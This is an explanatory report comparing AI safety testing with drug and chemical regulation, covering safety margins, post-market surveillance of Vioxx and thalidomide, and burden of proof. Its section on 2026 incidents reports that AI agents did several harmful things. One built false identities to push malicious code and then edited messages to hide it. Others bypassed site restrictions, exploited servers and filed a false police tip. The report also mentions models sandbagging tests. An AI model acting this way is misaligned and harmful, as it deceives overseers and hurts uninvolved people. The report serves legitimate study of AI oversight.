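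Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. They reflect what companies put in writing, which may differ from what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that limit, it is hard to say how wide a margin should be.

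The same margin would not give the same protection at every company either, because their thresholds differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI defines its levels by what the model can do, and Google DeepMind by how much extra harm would result. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

### Why half the score is not half the ability

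Dividing by a safety factor makes sense only on a ratio scale, where zero means none of the quantity and 20 is twice as much as 10. Doses in milligrams are on such a scale. A benchmark score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, and the last questions it learns to answer may be far harder than the first, so a score of 40% may not represent twice the capability of a score of 20%.

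*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving a margin by setting thresholds well below human expert level, for example halfway, and considers this especially important for models that anyone can download. If experts score 70 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test, novices 30 percent, and random guessers 25 percent, "halfway" could mean half the experts' score, which is 35 percent and barely better than the novices, or the midpoint between novices and experts, which is 50 percent. Neither score is necessarily halfway to being able to make a weapon. A model that scores 50 percent may be nearly useless to an attacker if the questions it gets wrong cover the steps at which most attempts fail, or almost as useful as an expert if those questions cover trivia.

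Scores of zero are another problem, because 10 times zero is still zero. Toxicologists avoid this problem because the NOAEL is a dose they gave. AI testers could start from the upper bound on the success rate, which is 13.9 percent after 20 failures, but multiplying that by 10 gives an impossible 139 percent.

Raman and colleagues also suggest a simpler margin, requiring the upper end of the confidence interval for a model's uplift to be below the threshold. This allows for chance without dividing anything, but it does not allow for poor elicitation or later improvements.

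### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers can measure it precisely on a ratio scale, but it is an incomplete guide to capability because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same compute. A model could therefore stay within a margin set in raw compute and still be more capable than the margin was meant to allow.

Anthropic's 2025 policy tried to solve this with "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms as well as training compute. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training compute. Anthropic required a full assessment at that fourfold increase, and called how to measure effective compute an open research question.

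In an example from the 2026 policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If the pace of progress then doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. The table shows how long different margins would last at these rates.

| Margin | Raw compute, 3x a year | Effective compute, 9x a year | Effective compute, 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
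| 4x | 15 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6x | 20 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 100x | 50 months | 25 months | 13 months |

At the fastest rate, even a factor of 100 would last only about a year.

Training compute also cannot measure how much a finished model improves through better tools. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, exploited far more software flaws when it was given better supporting software, without any further training. Anthropic used calendar months to account for such improvements because it had no better measure.

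### Months of progress

A margin in months is easy to understand, and policymakers can use it to see how long they have to prepare. Companies that sign the EU code already have to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. If a company expects this in 18 months and will repeat its tests in six, its margin is a year.

The weakness of a safety margin is that it depends on forecasts of AI progress. Forecasters have underestimated this progress before, for example on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Developers know more than outsiders about the models they are building, but a company that wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to predict slow progress.

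Negative results can also become outdated quickly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent. Suppose the best agent a year later succeeded on 40 percent. A developer who had allowed for a tenfold improvement on the first result would have expected at most 25 percent.

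Such a change can look large or modest depending on the measure. The success rate would have risen 16-fold and the odds of success 26-fold, but the failure rate would have fallen by only 38 percent. If the odds grew at a steady rate, the score would reach about 12 percent after six months. Under the EU code, that is normally the longest a company can go without updating its report on its most capable models. The score measures freelance work, and dangerous capabilities such as weapons development may improve faster or more slowly.

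The two scores would come from different models, so the first result could still hold for the 2025 agent, but the conclusion that AI agents can hardly do such work would be out of date. A developer therefore needs to say what its margin covers. A margin for the period until the next test must allow for new models, while a margin for one released model only has to allow for better tools, fine-tuning and techniques. If people can download the model, that second margin has to last indefinitely, because the developer cannot take the model back.

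### Task difficulty and expected harm

Testers can also measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. This is a ratio scale, since an eight-hour task takes four times as long as a two-hour one. Anthropic's 2025 policy used this measure as an early checkpoint. Anthropic considered showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks enough to rule out that it could replace an entry-level AI researcher.

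Task length is probably the best of the three units for software and cyberattacks, because testers can time people on many tasks and retest an old model with new tools on the same scale. It works less well in biology, where a laboratory task may take weeks because cells grow slowly, and the step most novices fail may last a minute. Testers would also have to time experts doing the dangerous work, or something close to it.

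For misuse, Anterola and colleagues prefer expected harm, which is also on a ratio scale. They multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. A tenfold margin then means that the estimated extra harm must be no more than a tenth of what society will accept.

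But the inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe the other values in their cyber model as illustrative. If each of the three inputs in the example could be three times too low, the result could be 27 times too low, which a tenfold margin would not cover. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number.

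### A factor from past models

Toxicologists have better evidence for some safety factors than for others. They compared the results of 90-day and long-term studies to decide how large the factor for a short study should be. AI researchers could gather similar evidence by retesting old models. This would supply the evidence on past accuracy that the EU code tells companies to consider.

1. They record the longest task, in hours of human work, that each model can complete half the time when it is released.
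2. A year later, they test the same model again with the best tools and techniques then available.
3. They divide the second figure by the first.
4. They choose a high percentile of these ratios as the safety factor.

Suppose a sample has 20 models, and each model's ratio is the length of task it can do after later improvements divided by the length it could do when first tested. The ratio is between 1 and 2 for 11 models, between 2 and 4 for six, and 5, 6 and 14 for the other three. The 95th percentile is about 6, because 19 of the 20 ratios are no higher. If the developer considers 60-hour tasks dangerous, it should add safeguards once a new model can do tasks a sixth as long, or 10 hours. A model that can do eight-hour tasks would not need them under this rule, but if it later improved as much as the worst case in the sample, it could do 112-hour tasks.

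Twenty models are too few to set the safety factor precisely. Even if the factor is set at the largest ratio, 14, up to 13.9 percent of future models could exceed it. This is the one-sided 95 percent upper bound, the same as for a success rate after 20 failures and no successes. Researchers would need 59 models to show, at the same confidence level, that no more than 5 percent will exceed the largest ratio. Models are also not independent, because one new technique can improve many of them at once. If progress in tools speeds up, past ratios will be too low.

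The ratio combines ability that testers missed at release with ability that later tools added. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the missed ability. It places all dangers on a single scale and describes the tests by a detection rate r, which is higher where testers have more or better tests. If r is the same everywhere, the probability that the tests underestimate a model by more than g levels is e^(−rg). The average underestimate is then about 1/r, and a margin of about 3/r is enough 95 percent of the time. That margin is three levels if r is 1 and six if r is 0.5.

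The model suggests that margins should be widest where tests are sparsest, which may well be at the most dangerous levels. But it requires a value for r, which Bova and colleagues acknowledge is usually hard to estimate. Real dangers also may not fit on one scale, since an AI system can be good at cyberattacks and poor at biology.

To calculate the ratios, researchers would need access to old models without their safeguards, records of how the original testers elicited each model's abilities, and tasks hard enough that later results do not reach the maximum score. They would have to choose the models in advance, because people are more likely to retest a model when they suspect the first test missed something. GPT-4 Turbo's gain from better software is striking but probably not typical.

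Developers hold most of this material for their own models, but it isn't clear that any has calculated a series of ratios from it. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was very difficult to estimate how much a model might improve in the months after testing, and that its forecasts were informal. The AI Office may be able to assemble some of the data, because the reports it receives include test results and descriptions of the elicitation. Independent researchers could start now with models that anyone can download.

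### Is a rough factor better than none?

The history of toxicology gives some support for using a rough factor. The factor of 100 began as a guess, but because the number was public, scientists could test it, split it into parts and replace a part when they had better data. They could not have done this with a margin described only as "appropriate". A published number also makes it harder to weaken a policy unnoticed. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments appear to have become weaker without a clear justification. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds because waiting for better data leaves society unprotected.

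The opposing argument is that a safety factor can make a bad test look cautious. Dividing the monkeys' dose by 500 did not protect the TGN1412 volunteers, because the monkeys lacked the reaction that injured the volunteers. Likewise, if an AI model deliberately underperforms on a test, or lacks a tool that an attacker will have, its score is weak evidence of its real ability, and multiplying the score by a safety factor does not fix this. A margin is also meant to give warning as a model approaches the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that weaker forms of a dangerous capability will always appear first, and if they are right, a model could cross the whole margin between one test and the next.

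A very wide margin would require safeguards even on models that pose little danger, and those safeguards could block legitimate work such as medical research. Companies would then have a stronger reason to move the threshold or look for an easier test.

For cyberattacks, a rough safety factor seems better than none, because testers can time tasks, retest old models and correct the number. The factor should set the point at which a developer adds safeguards or tests more thoroughly, and a result below that point should have an expiry date. For biological weapons, any factor would currently be a guess, because nobody has measured the underlying quantity well. A developer that cannot rule out that its model would seriously help someone make such a weapon has better grounds for adding safeguards than for dividing a test score by ten.

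## What comes to light only after a drug or a model is released?

A safety margin doesn't cover a harm that nobody thought to test for, so drug regulators keep collecting evidence after they approve a drug. This post-market surveillance often reveals risks that the trials missed, sometimes years later. AI developers have begun to monitor their released models too. They can see more than drug regulators in some ways, but they might learn of a danger too late to prevent the worst harms.

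### One new drug in three

In a 2017 study in the medical journal JAMA, Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. About 32 percent had at least one safety event after approval, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years (Medical Xpress, *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval*, 2017).

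This does not mean that a third of new drugs are unsafe. Downing and colleagues counted three kinds of event, 123 in all:

- 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind of warning on a drug's label
- 59 safety communications, in which FDA alerts doctors and patients to a risk
- 3 withdrawals from the market

The drug therefore stayed on sale after all but three of the events. Many drugs with a boxed warning are still worth taking, because doctors can avoid giving them to the patients most at risk.

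The rate of safety actions after approval depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, based on limited evidence. It reports a rate of 69 percent, but that includes ordinary new warnings on the label. Without those, the rate would be at most 23 percent. Only two of the 52 drugs left the market for safety reasons.

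The 32 percent is also an imperfect measure of what the trials missed. It includes some risks that regulators may have suspected at approval, and it leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet. A drug could have a clean record only because few people take it. More harms emerge with longer follow-up. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of treatments first tested in rodents, cites an older estimate that a new drug has a 20 percent chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal within 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings in that study took more than seven years to appear.

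Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* quotes Downing as saying that some uncertainty about a drug's risks and benefits remains when it is approved, and that researchers should keep producing useful evidence afterwards.

### A sedative for pregnant women

Thalidomide is the best-known case of a drug whose harm appeared only after release. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of whom were born with shortened or missing limbs. The company withdrew it in West Germany in late 1961, after doctors there and in Australia linked it to the birth defects.

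When thalidomide was released, companies did not routinely test drugs on pregnant animals, and adults who took it showed no sign that it could cause birth defects. The drug damages the embryo during a period of about two weeks early in pregnancy, so a trial could have included thousands of men and older women without finding a single case.

Testing pregnant rats might not have helped either, because rats and mice are much less sensitive to this effect than rabbits, monkeys and people. A company that tested only pregnant rats could have got a clean result and felt more confident about selling the drug to pregnant women. Regulators now normally expect tests on pregnant animals of two species, usually rats and rabbits.

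Doctors eventually noticed the harm thalidomide caused because the limb defects were so unusual. A doctor who had never seen such a case and then saw several in a few months had good reason to look for a new cause.

### More heart attacks among people who already have them

Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, caused a harm that was much harder to notice because it raised the risk of heart attacks, which many older people with arthritis have anyway. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999, and more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

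The usual trials before approval are too small and too short to reliably reveal that a drug doubles the rate of an uncommon harm such as a heart attack. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If 0.7 percent of patients have a heart attack or a similar event each year and a drug doubles that rate, researchers running a six-month trial with 500 people in each group would expect about two events without the drug and three or four with it. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

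The first strong sign that Vioxx might cause heart attacks came in 2000 from VIGOR, a Merck trial with 8,076 patients. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts that patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and gut injuries as those on naproxen, an older painkiller, but more heart attacks. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports a fivefold difference in heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The researchers who ran the trial suggested that naproxen was protective.

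According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, FDA then prepared two reports in February 2001 on possible heart problems with Vioxx. It had Merck add precautions to the label but did not ask for the further safety trials that outside scientists wanted.

The trial that settled the question, APPROVe, was designed to test whether Vioxx would stop growths in the bowel from returning. Merck gave either Vioxx or a placebo to 2,586 people who had had such growths. The Vioxx group had 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events and the placebo group had 26, or about 3.6 percent against 2.0 percent. If the drug had no effect on these events, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2.5 percent of the time. Merck then withdrew the drug worldwide.

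### Could they have known in 2000?

Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, argued that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx (rofecoxib) several years earlier. They pooled the randomised trials in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on Vioxx was 2.3 times as high as in the comparison groups (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33).

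Most of the evidence came from comparisons with naproxen. *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, gives the breakdown for all the trials:

| Vioxx compared with | Relative risk of heart attack | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.04 | 0.34 to 3.12 |
| Other painkillers of the same type | 1.55 | 0.55 to 4.36 |
| Naproxen | 2.93 | 1.36 to 6.33 |
| All of these | 2.24 | 1.24 to 4.02 |

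The placebo estimate is almost exactly 1, but its interval extends to 3.12, above the limit of 1.8 that the FDA later set for the heart risks of new diabetes drugs.

Naproxen was probably not protective enough to explain the difference. To produce a relative risk of 2.93 by itself, it would have to prevent about two thirds of heart attacks. Jüni and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies and found that it prevented about 14 percent, with a confidence interval that reached only 25 percent.

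Others thought the evidence was still too weak. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, in an Australian medical journal, states that before APPROVe no adequately sized randomised trial had given conclusive evidence. This fairly describes the placebo data, but it was a better reason to run a large trial in 2001 than to wait, and nobody ran a large trial of heart risk. The case for withdrawing the drug at once was less clear, because the lower end of the pooled interval was only a 22 percent increase.

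### Reports without a denominator

Regulators learn of many harms from doctors and patients who choose to report them. These reports are cheap to collect and can cover anyone who takes the drug, including people the trials left out. But regulators do not know how many cases went unreported, and may not know how many people took the drug.

Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports of liver failure in people taking a new drug. If doctors report one case in ten, there were 400 cases. That is one in 2,500 users if a million people took the drug, or one in 250 if 100,000 did. Some of those people would have had liver failure without the drug.

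Analysts partly get around this by comparing the reports about one drug with the reports about others. If liver failure makes up 3 percent of the reports about one drug and 1 percent of the reports about all others, the drug deserves a closer look. This method can also mislead, because doctors may report more cases of liver failure after a newspaper story links it to the drug, even if no more cases occur.

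*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious drug reactions go unreported. It adds that voluntary reports are poor at revealing delayed harms and harms that are already common without the drug. For example, a doctor whose 74-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect the arthritis tablets, because heart attacks are common at that age.

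### Searching medical records

Researchers can instead look for harms in the records that doctors already keep. Moslemzadeh and colleagues did this for Vioxx with a large database of British patients. They found 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure between 1999 and 2004, and analysed them in two ways:

- They compared these patients with 10,745 similar users who had not had such an event. People currently taking Vioxx had an 18 percent higher risk than people who had stopped more than six months earlier.
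- They compared each patient's last three months before the event with earlier periods in the same patient's life. This removes differences between patients, such as a family history of heart disease. The risk was 83 percent higher while patients were taking Vioxx.

The researchers then repeated the analysis using only the data available after one year, two years and so on. The comparison within patients would have given a significant result after two years and the comparison between patients after three, but the drug stayed on the market for more than five years.

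The two-year figure is probably optimistic. Moslemzadeh and colleagues already knew which drug and which harm to look for, whereas a regulator searching for hundreds of harms in hundreds of drugs would find many false alarms. The estimated risk after two years was also nearly fourfold, more than twice the final estimate. Comparisons within patients can exaggerate the danger of a new drug while its use is spreading, because patients are more likely to be taking it late in the period than early, whether or not it harms them.

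Moslemzadeh and colleagues also suggest that Vioxx may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. They get this figure by multiplying the drug's 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. This estimate is probably too high, because patients in that trial took the drug for up to three years. In the British records, about half of the current users without an event had taken it continuously for three months or less.

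### Studies ordered after approval

FDA can require a company to run further studies after approval, and a company can agree to others voluntarily. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* examines 110 drugs that FDA approved between 2009 and 2012. It finds that 88 percent had at least one required study, but some of these requirements did not involve a new study in patients. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* covers the same 110 drugs and finds that for a third of them, FDA and the company had arranged no new clinical study. One of these was apixaban, a widely prescribed drug that prevents blood clots.

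A study done after approval can also be too weak to show whether a drug causes harm. South Korea has long made companies follow patients who take a new drug. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 of these studies, and none had a comparison group. In one, 7.5 percent of patients had a serious medical problem, but nobody can tell how many would have had one without the drug. A study like this could have followed thousands of Vioxx users and still missed the extra heart attacks.

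Even in APPROVe, researchers at first recorded harms only during treatment and for 14 days afterwards, Health Imaging's *Lancet* reports. They had to go back later to learn what happened to patients after they stopped taking the drug.

### The monitoring duty in the EU code

AI developers that sign the EU's voluntary code accept a similar duty. Its Measure 3.5 covers post-market monitoring, and Measure 1.2 makes this monitoring part of a continuous assessment of risk. The European Commission's text requires companies to do three things throughout a model's life:

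1. They run lighter tests at set points, for example after a certain time, or when more people gain access or the model gets new tools.
2. They monitor the model after it goes on the market.
3. They take serious incidents into account.

If any of this raises concern, the company has to broaden its assessment or repeat it in full. The code also explains that companies should start keeping records before anything goes wrong, because the information needed to understand an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the company hears of it.

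Drug regulators get reports directly from doctors and patients, so they do not have to rely on the manufacturer. For AI, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for whistleblowers, because existing legal protections were limited.

### Two incidents from 2026

The most detailed recent reports of AI models doing unexpected harm come from testing and internal use. They describe how the models behaved, rather than dangerous abilities that developers missed before release.

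AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the more serious case. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on its cyber ranges with open internet access and without the usual filters. In ten of the 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 6.6 percent if all five share the same rate. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

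In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody objected in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI discovered this partly by luck. It had no monitoring built to watch the test while it was running, but its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour began. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

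In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases, some on US government websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

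Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than 11 weeks later.

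A developer has more control over its own tests than over how its customers use a model. A false police report from an internal test can go undiscovered for more than two months, so similar actions by a customer's copy of the model could easily go undiscovered for longer.

### Abilities that release tests missed

A closer parallel to Vioxx would be a model that passed its release tests and later proved to have a dangerous ability. GPT-4 Turbo comes close, but the test that underestimated it came from outside researchers and was not part of OpenAI's decision to release the model.

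Some models may also gain an ability after release. Developers of AI models for designing proteins can leave dangerous biological data out of the training. In October 2026, AISI reported that this safeguard worked well in models that anyone can download, but that it might not survive further training by users. A negative result at release could therefore be correct even if the model later became dangerous. A drug's effects on the body do not change in this way, although doctors may give it to new kinds of patients.

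A few striking cases cannot show how often release tests fail. Like voluntary drug reports, they lack a denominator. Researchers could copy Downing and colleagues instead:

1. They list every leading model released over several years.
2. For each model, they record which dangerous abilities the developer said it lacked.
3. They follow each model for a fixed period, such as two years.
4. They count separately how often the developer withdrew the model, added safeguards or corrected its original claim.

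The count would be useful only if somebody kept testing old models. Developers replace their leading models far more often than every 4.2 years, the median delay for drugs. If hidden abilities took that long to appear, the evidence would mostly concern models that few people still used, though it might show which kinds of release test tend to miss such abilities.

### What a developer can see and switch off

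A developer that hosts a model on its own computers has a large advantage over a drug company, which cannot look back at what happened after every dose. The developer can record every request and answer, so it knows the total number of uses and can search the records later. After Anthropic learned that some of its models had reached the real internet during tests, it searched 481 million transcripts and found four such models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

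But searching on this scale produces false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 481 million transcripts contain serious misuse, and an automatic filter catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000. The filter would flag about 481,000 harmless transcripts, or more than 5,000 for each real case it caught. The developer would need further filters to narrow these down before people could check the remaining transcripts. The developer also has to know what to look for, as Moslemzadeh and colleagues did with Vioxx.

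A developer can switch off a hosted model within minutes or restrict who may use it. Drug regulators also sometimes restrict a drug instead of banning it. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls to keep pregnant women from taking it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to selected partners first. This kind of release resembles the early phases of a drug trial and shares a weakness with the testing of thalidomide. A developer that admits only trusted partners leaves out the people most likely to misuse the model, so a trial period without incidents provides little evidence about them.

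Being able to withdraw a product quickly matters only if somebody decides to do it. More than three years passed between FDA's reports on Vioxx and its withdrawal, and the delay was not caused by any difficulty in removing it from pharmacies. Merck had a commercial reason to prefer the theory that naproxen was protective. An AI developer has a similar reason to interpret early signs of trouble favourably, and outsiders cannot see its logs. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a journal article on celecoxib, a painkiller similar to Vioxx, in which researchers reported fewer ulcers after six months but left out the 12-month results they already had, which showed no advantage.

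Once a model's weights, the numbers that define it, are public, anyone can copy them, run the model in private and remove its safeguards. The original developer cannot see how people use the copies or switch them off. When a company withdraws a drug, the remaining tablets are eventually used up or expire, but people can keep copying a downloaded model indefinitely. Monitoring can still reveal that such a model is dangerous. Governments could use that warning to strengthen other defences, and it can also affect the decision to publish the next model.

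### Which model caused the attack?

Patients who suffer a side effect usually want a doctor to find the cause, whereas people who misuse an AI model try to hide what they are doing. They can split a dangerous project into requests that look harmless, spread them over several accounts, or do the last steps without the model.

Cyberattacks show how hard it can be to trace harm to one model. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers took software that security testers had built to run AI agents through an attack, and combined it with cheap open models or with hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC named six such programs. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the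 European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

An investigator who identifies Artex may therefore still not know which model the attacker used. If the attacker ran an open model privately, no developer has a record of it. If the attacker went through a reseller, the developer may see only the reseller's account in its logs, with the attacker's requests mixed in with those of many other customers.

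It is also hard to say how much harm the AI added. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, using tools a typical attacker could already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Some of the attacks would have happened anyway, just as some Vioxx users would have had heart attacks without the drug. Merck could compare Vioxx with a placebo, but nobody can assign a group of criminals to work without AI. Researchers could check whether attacks increase after a model is released, but developers release models so often that several could explain the same increase.

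The NCSC also probably announced the rise in AI-assisted attacks about two months after it began. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more software flaws, although companies were finding many more. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September. The two statements measure slightly different things. The NCSC also considers the current tools noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be.

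### When the first case is too many

Drug surveillance relies on data from people the drug has already harmed. Jüni and colleagues needed data on 52 heart attacks to detect the danger of Vioxx, and thousands of babies were affected before companies stopped selling thalidomide. Society accepts some of this harm because each case affects one person and regulators can act before most of the possible harm occurs. If somebody used an AI model to start a pandemic, the first such misuse could kill millions, and withdrawing the model once it was detected would do little good.

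Developers can look for earlier signs instead. Drug researchers watch for raised liver enzymes in patients' blood, which can indicate damage before the liver fails. The AI equivalents would include requests that a filter blocked, plots that police stopped and attacks that narrowly failed. AISI's incident was a near miss, because a careful maintainer was the main obstacle to the malicious code. Early signs are less useful if a dangerous ability arrives suddenly, as Barnett and Thiergart fear it might.

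A year without any such signs is another negative result. Suppose the monitoring detects 30 percent of serious attempts to misuse a model. The developer would have a 70 percent chance of seeing nothing if there was one attempt during the year, and about a 17 percent chance if there were five unrelated attempts. Seeing nothing for a year is therefore fairly good evidence that attempts were not frequent, but weak evidence that there were none, and a single successful attempt could cause a catastrophe.

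## Who must prove what when the tests cannot settle the question?

When tests leave it unclear whether a product is dangerous, regulators still have to decide whether a company may sell it. A new drug stays off the market until its maker supplies good evidence, so a weak test counts against the drug. For decades, by contrast, US law let companies keep selling industrial chemicals with only weak tests or no tests at all.

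### No evidence, no sale

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls the drug system "approval regulation," in which the regulator requires a company to test its product before taking the next step, then uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* (Benamouzig and Carpenter, 2025) describes the same system as a minimum set of experiments combined with a state veto. A government can have one without the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, made developers report certain test results but did not let officials block releases.

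The combination gives companies a reason to run informative tests. A company earns nothing from a drug until the regulator approves it, so a trial too small to support a conclusion wastes money. Carpenter and Ezell add that a company with more drugs in development wants to stay on good terms with the regulator. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI companies lack similar motives, because large technology firms can often treat fines as a budgeted expense.

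The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave chemical companies nearly the opposite incentive. Congress let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on sale. Before EPA could order tests on one of them, it generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure was substantial. The possible risk was hard to show without tests, and in the law's first three decades EPA required them for only about 200 of these chemicals. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but it did not have to run any toxicity tests. Companies that did test a chemical had to report any substantial risk they found, so they could avoid having to report by not testing.

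Congress changed the law in 2016. EPA must now decide whether each new chemical is safe before its maker can sell it, and the agency can order tests more easily. Older chemicals are still sold while EPA reviews them in small batches.

### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Under either system, the maker usually runs the tests or pays for them. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest testing companies in the United States in the 1970s, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals for their makers. In 1976, an FDA pathologist, Adrian Gross, found serious problems in its rat study of naproxen, the painkiller that Merck later compared with Vioxx.

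Investigators later found that many animals had decomposed before anybody examined them, that staff had replaced dead animals without recording it, and that reports contained results of tests that nobody had done. EPA and its Canadian counterpart reviewed the laboratory's pesticide studies and judged most of them invalid. A jury convicted three of the laboratory's former managers in 1983.

Negative results are especially easy to produce this way, because a pathologist who doesn't examine the tissue won't find a tumour. The client also has little reason to question a report of no harm.

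FDA issued rules for good laboratory practice in 1978, and EPA followed in 1983. Under FDA's rules, a laboratory has to:

- write a protocol before the study starts
- put one named scientist in charge of the study
- have staff who are not working on the study check how it is run
- keep the raw data and tissue samples
- let government inspectors in

If a laboratory refuses an inspection, FDA will not consider its study in support of an application.

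These rules help a regulator confirm that a study took place as described, but they do little to show that the study could have detected the harm. A laboratory could follow them all and still test a weak oestrogen on rats that barely respond to oestrogen.

### What outsiders can check in an AI evaluation

Regulators and outside scientists can check a drug trial in ways that are mostly unavailable for AI evaluations. Since 2007, US law has required companies to register most drug trials after phase 1 in a public database, including the main outcomes they will measure. This makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Kaur wants AI developers to publish a similar plan before each evaluation, covering the harms they will test for, the rates they aim to detect, how they will choose the prompts, and what result would change their decision. Developers already publish capability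 thresholds in advance, but a threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" lets them decide afterwards which score counts.

Drug companies also give the FDA results for individual patients and animals, so its staff can redo the analysis. Kaur's review of nine documents found that AI developers seldom publish even how many trials they ran and how many answers were harmful. They have a good reason to keep some transcripts secret, since a transcript might contain instructions for a weapon, but the totals would reveal nothing dangerous.

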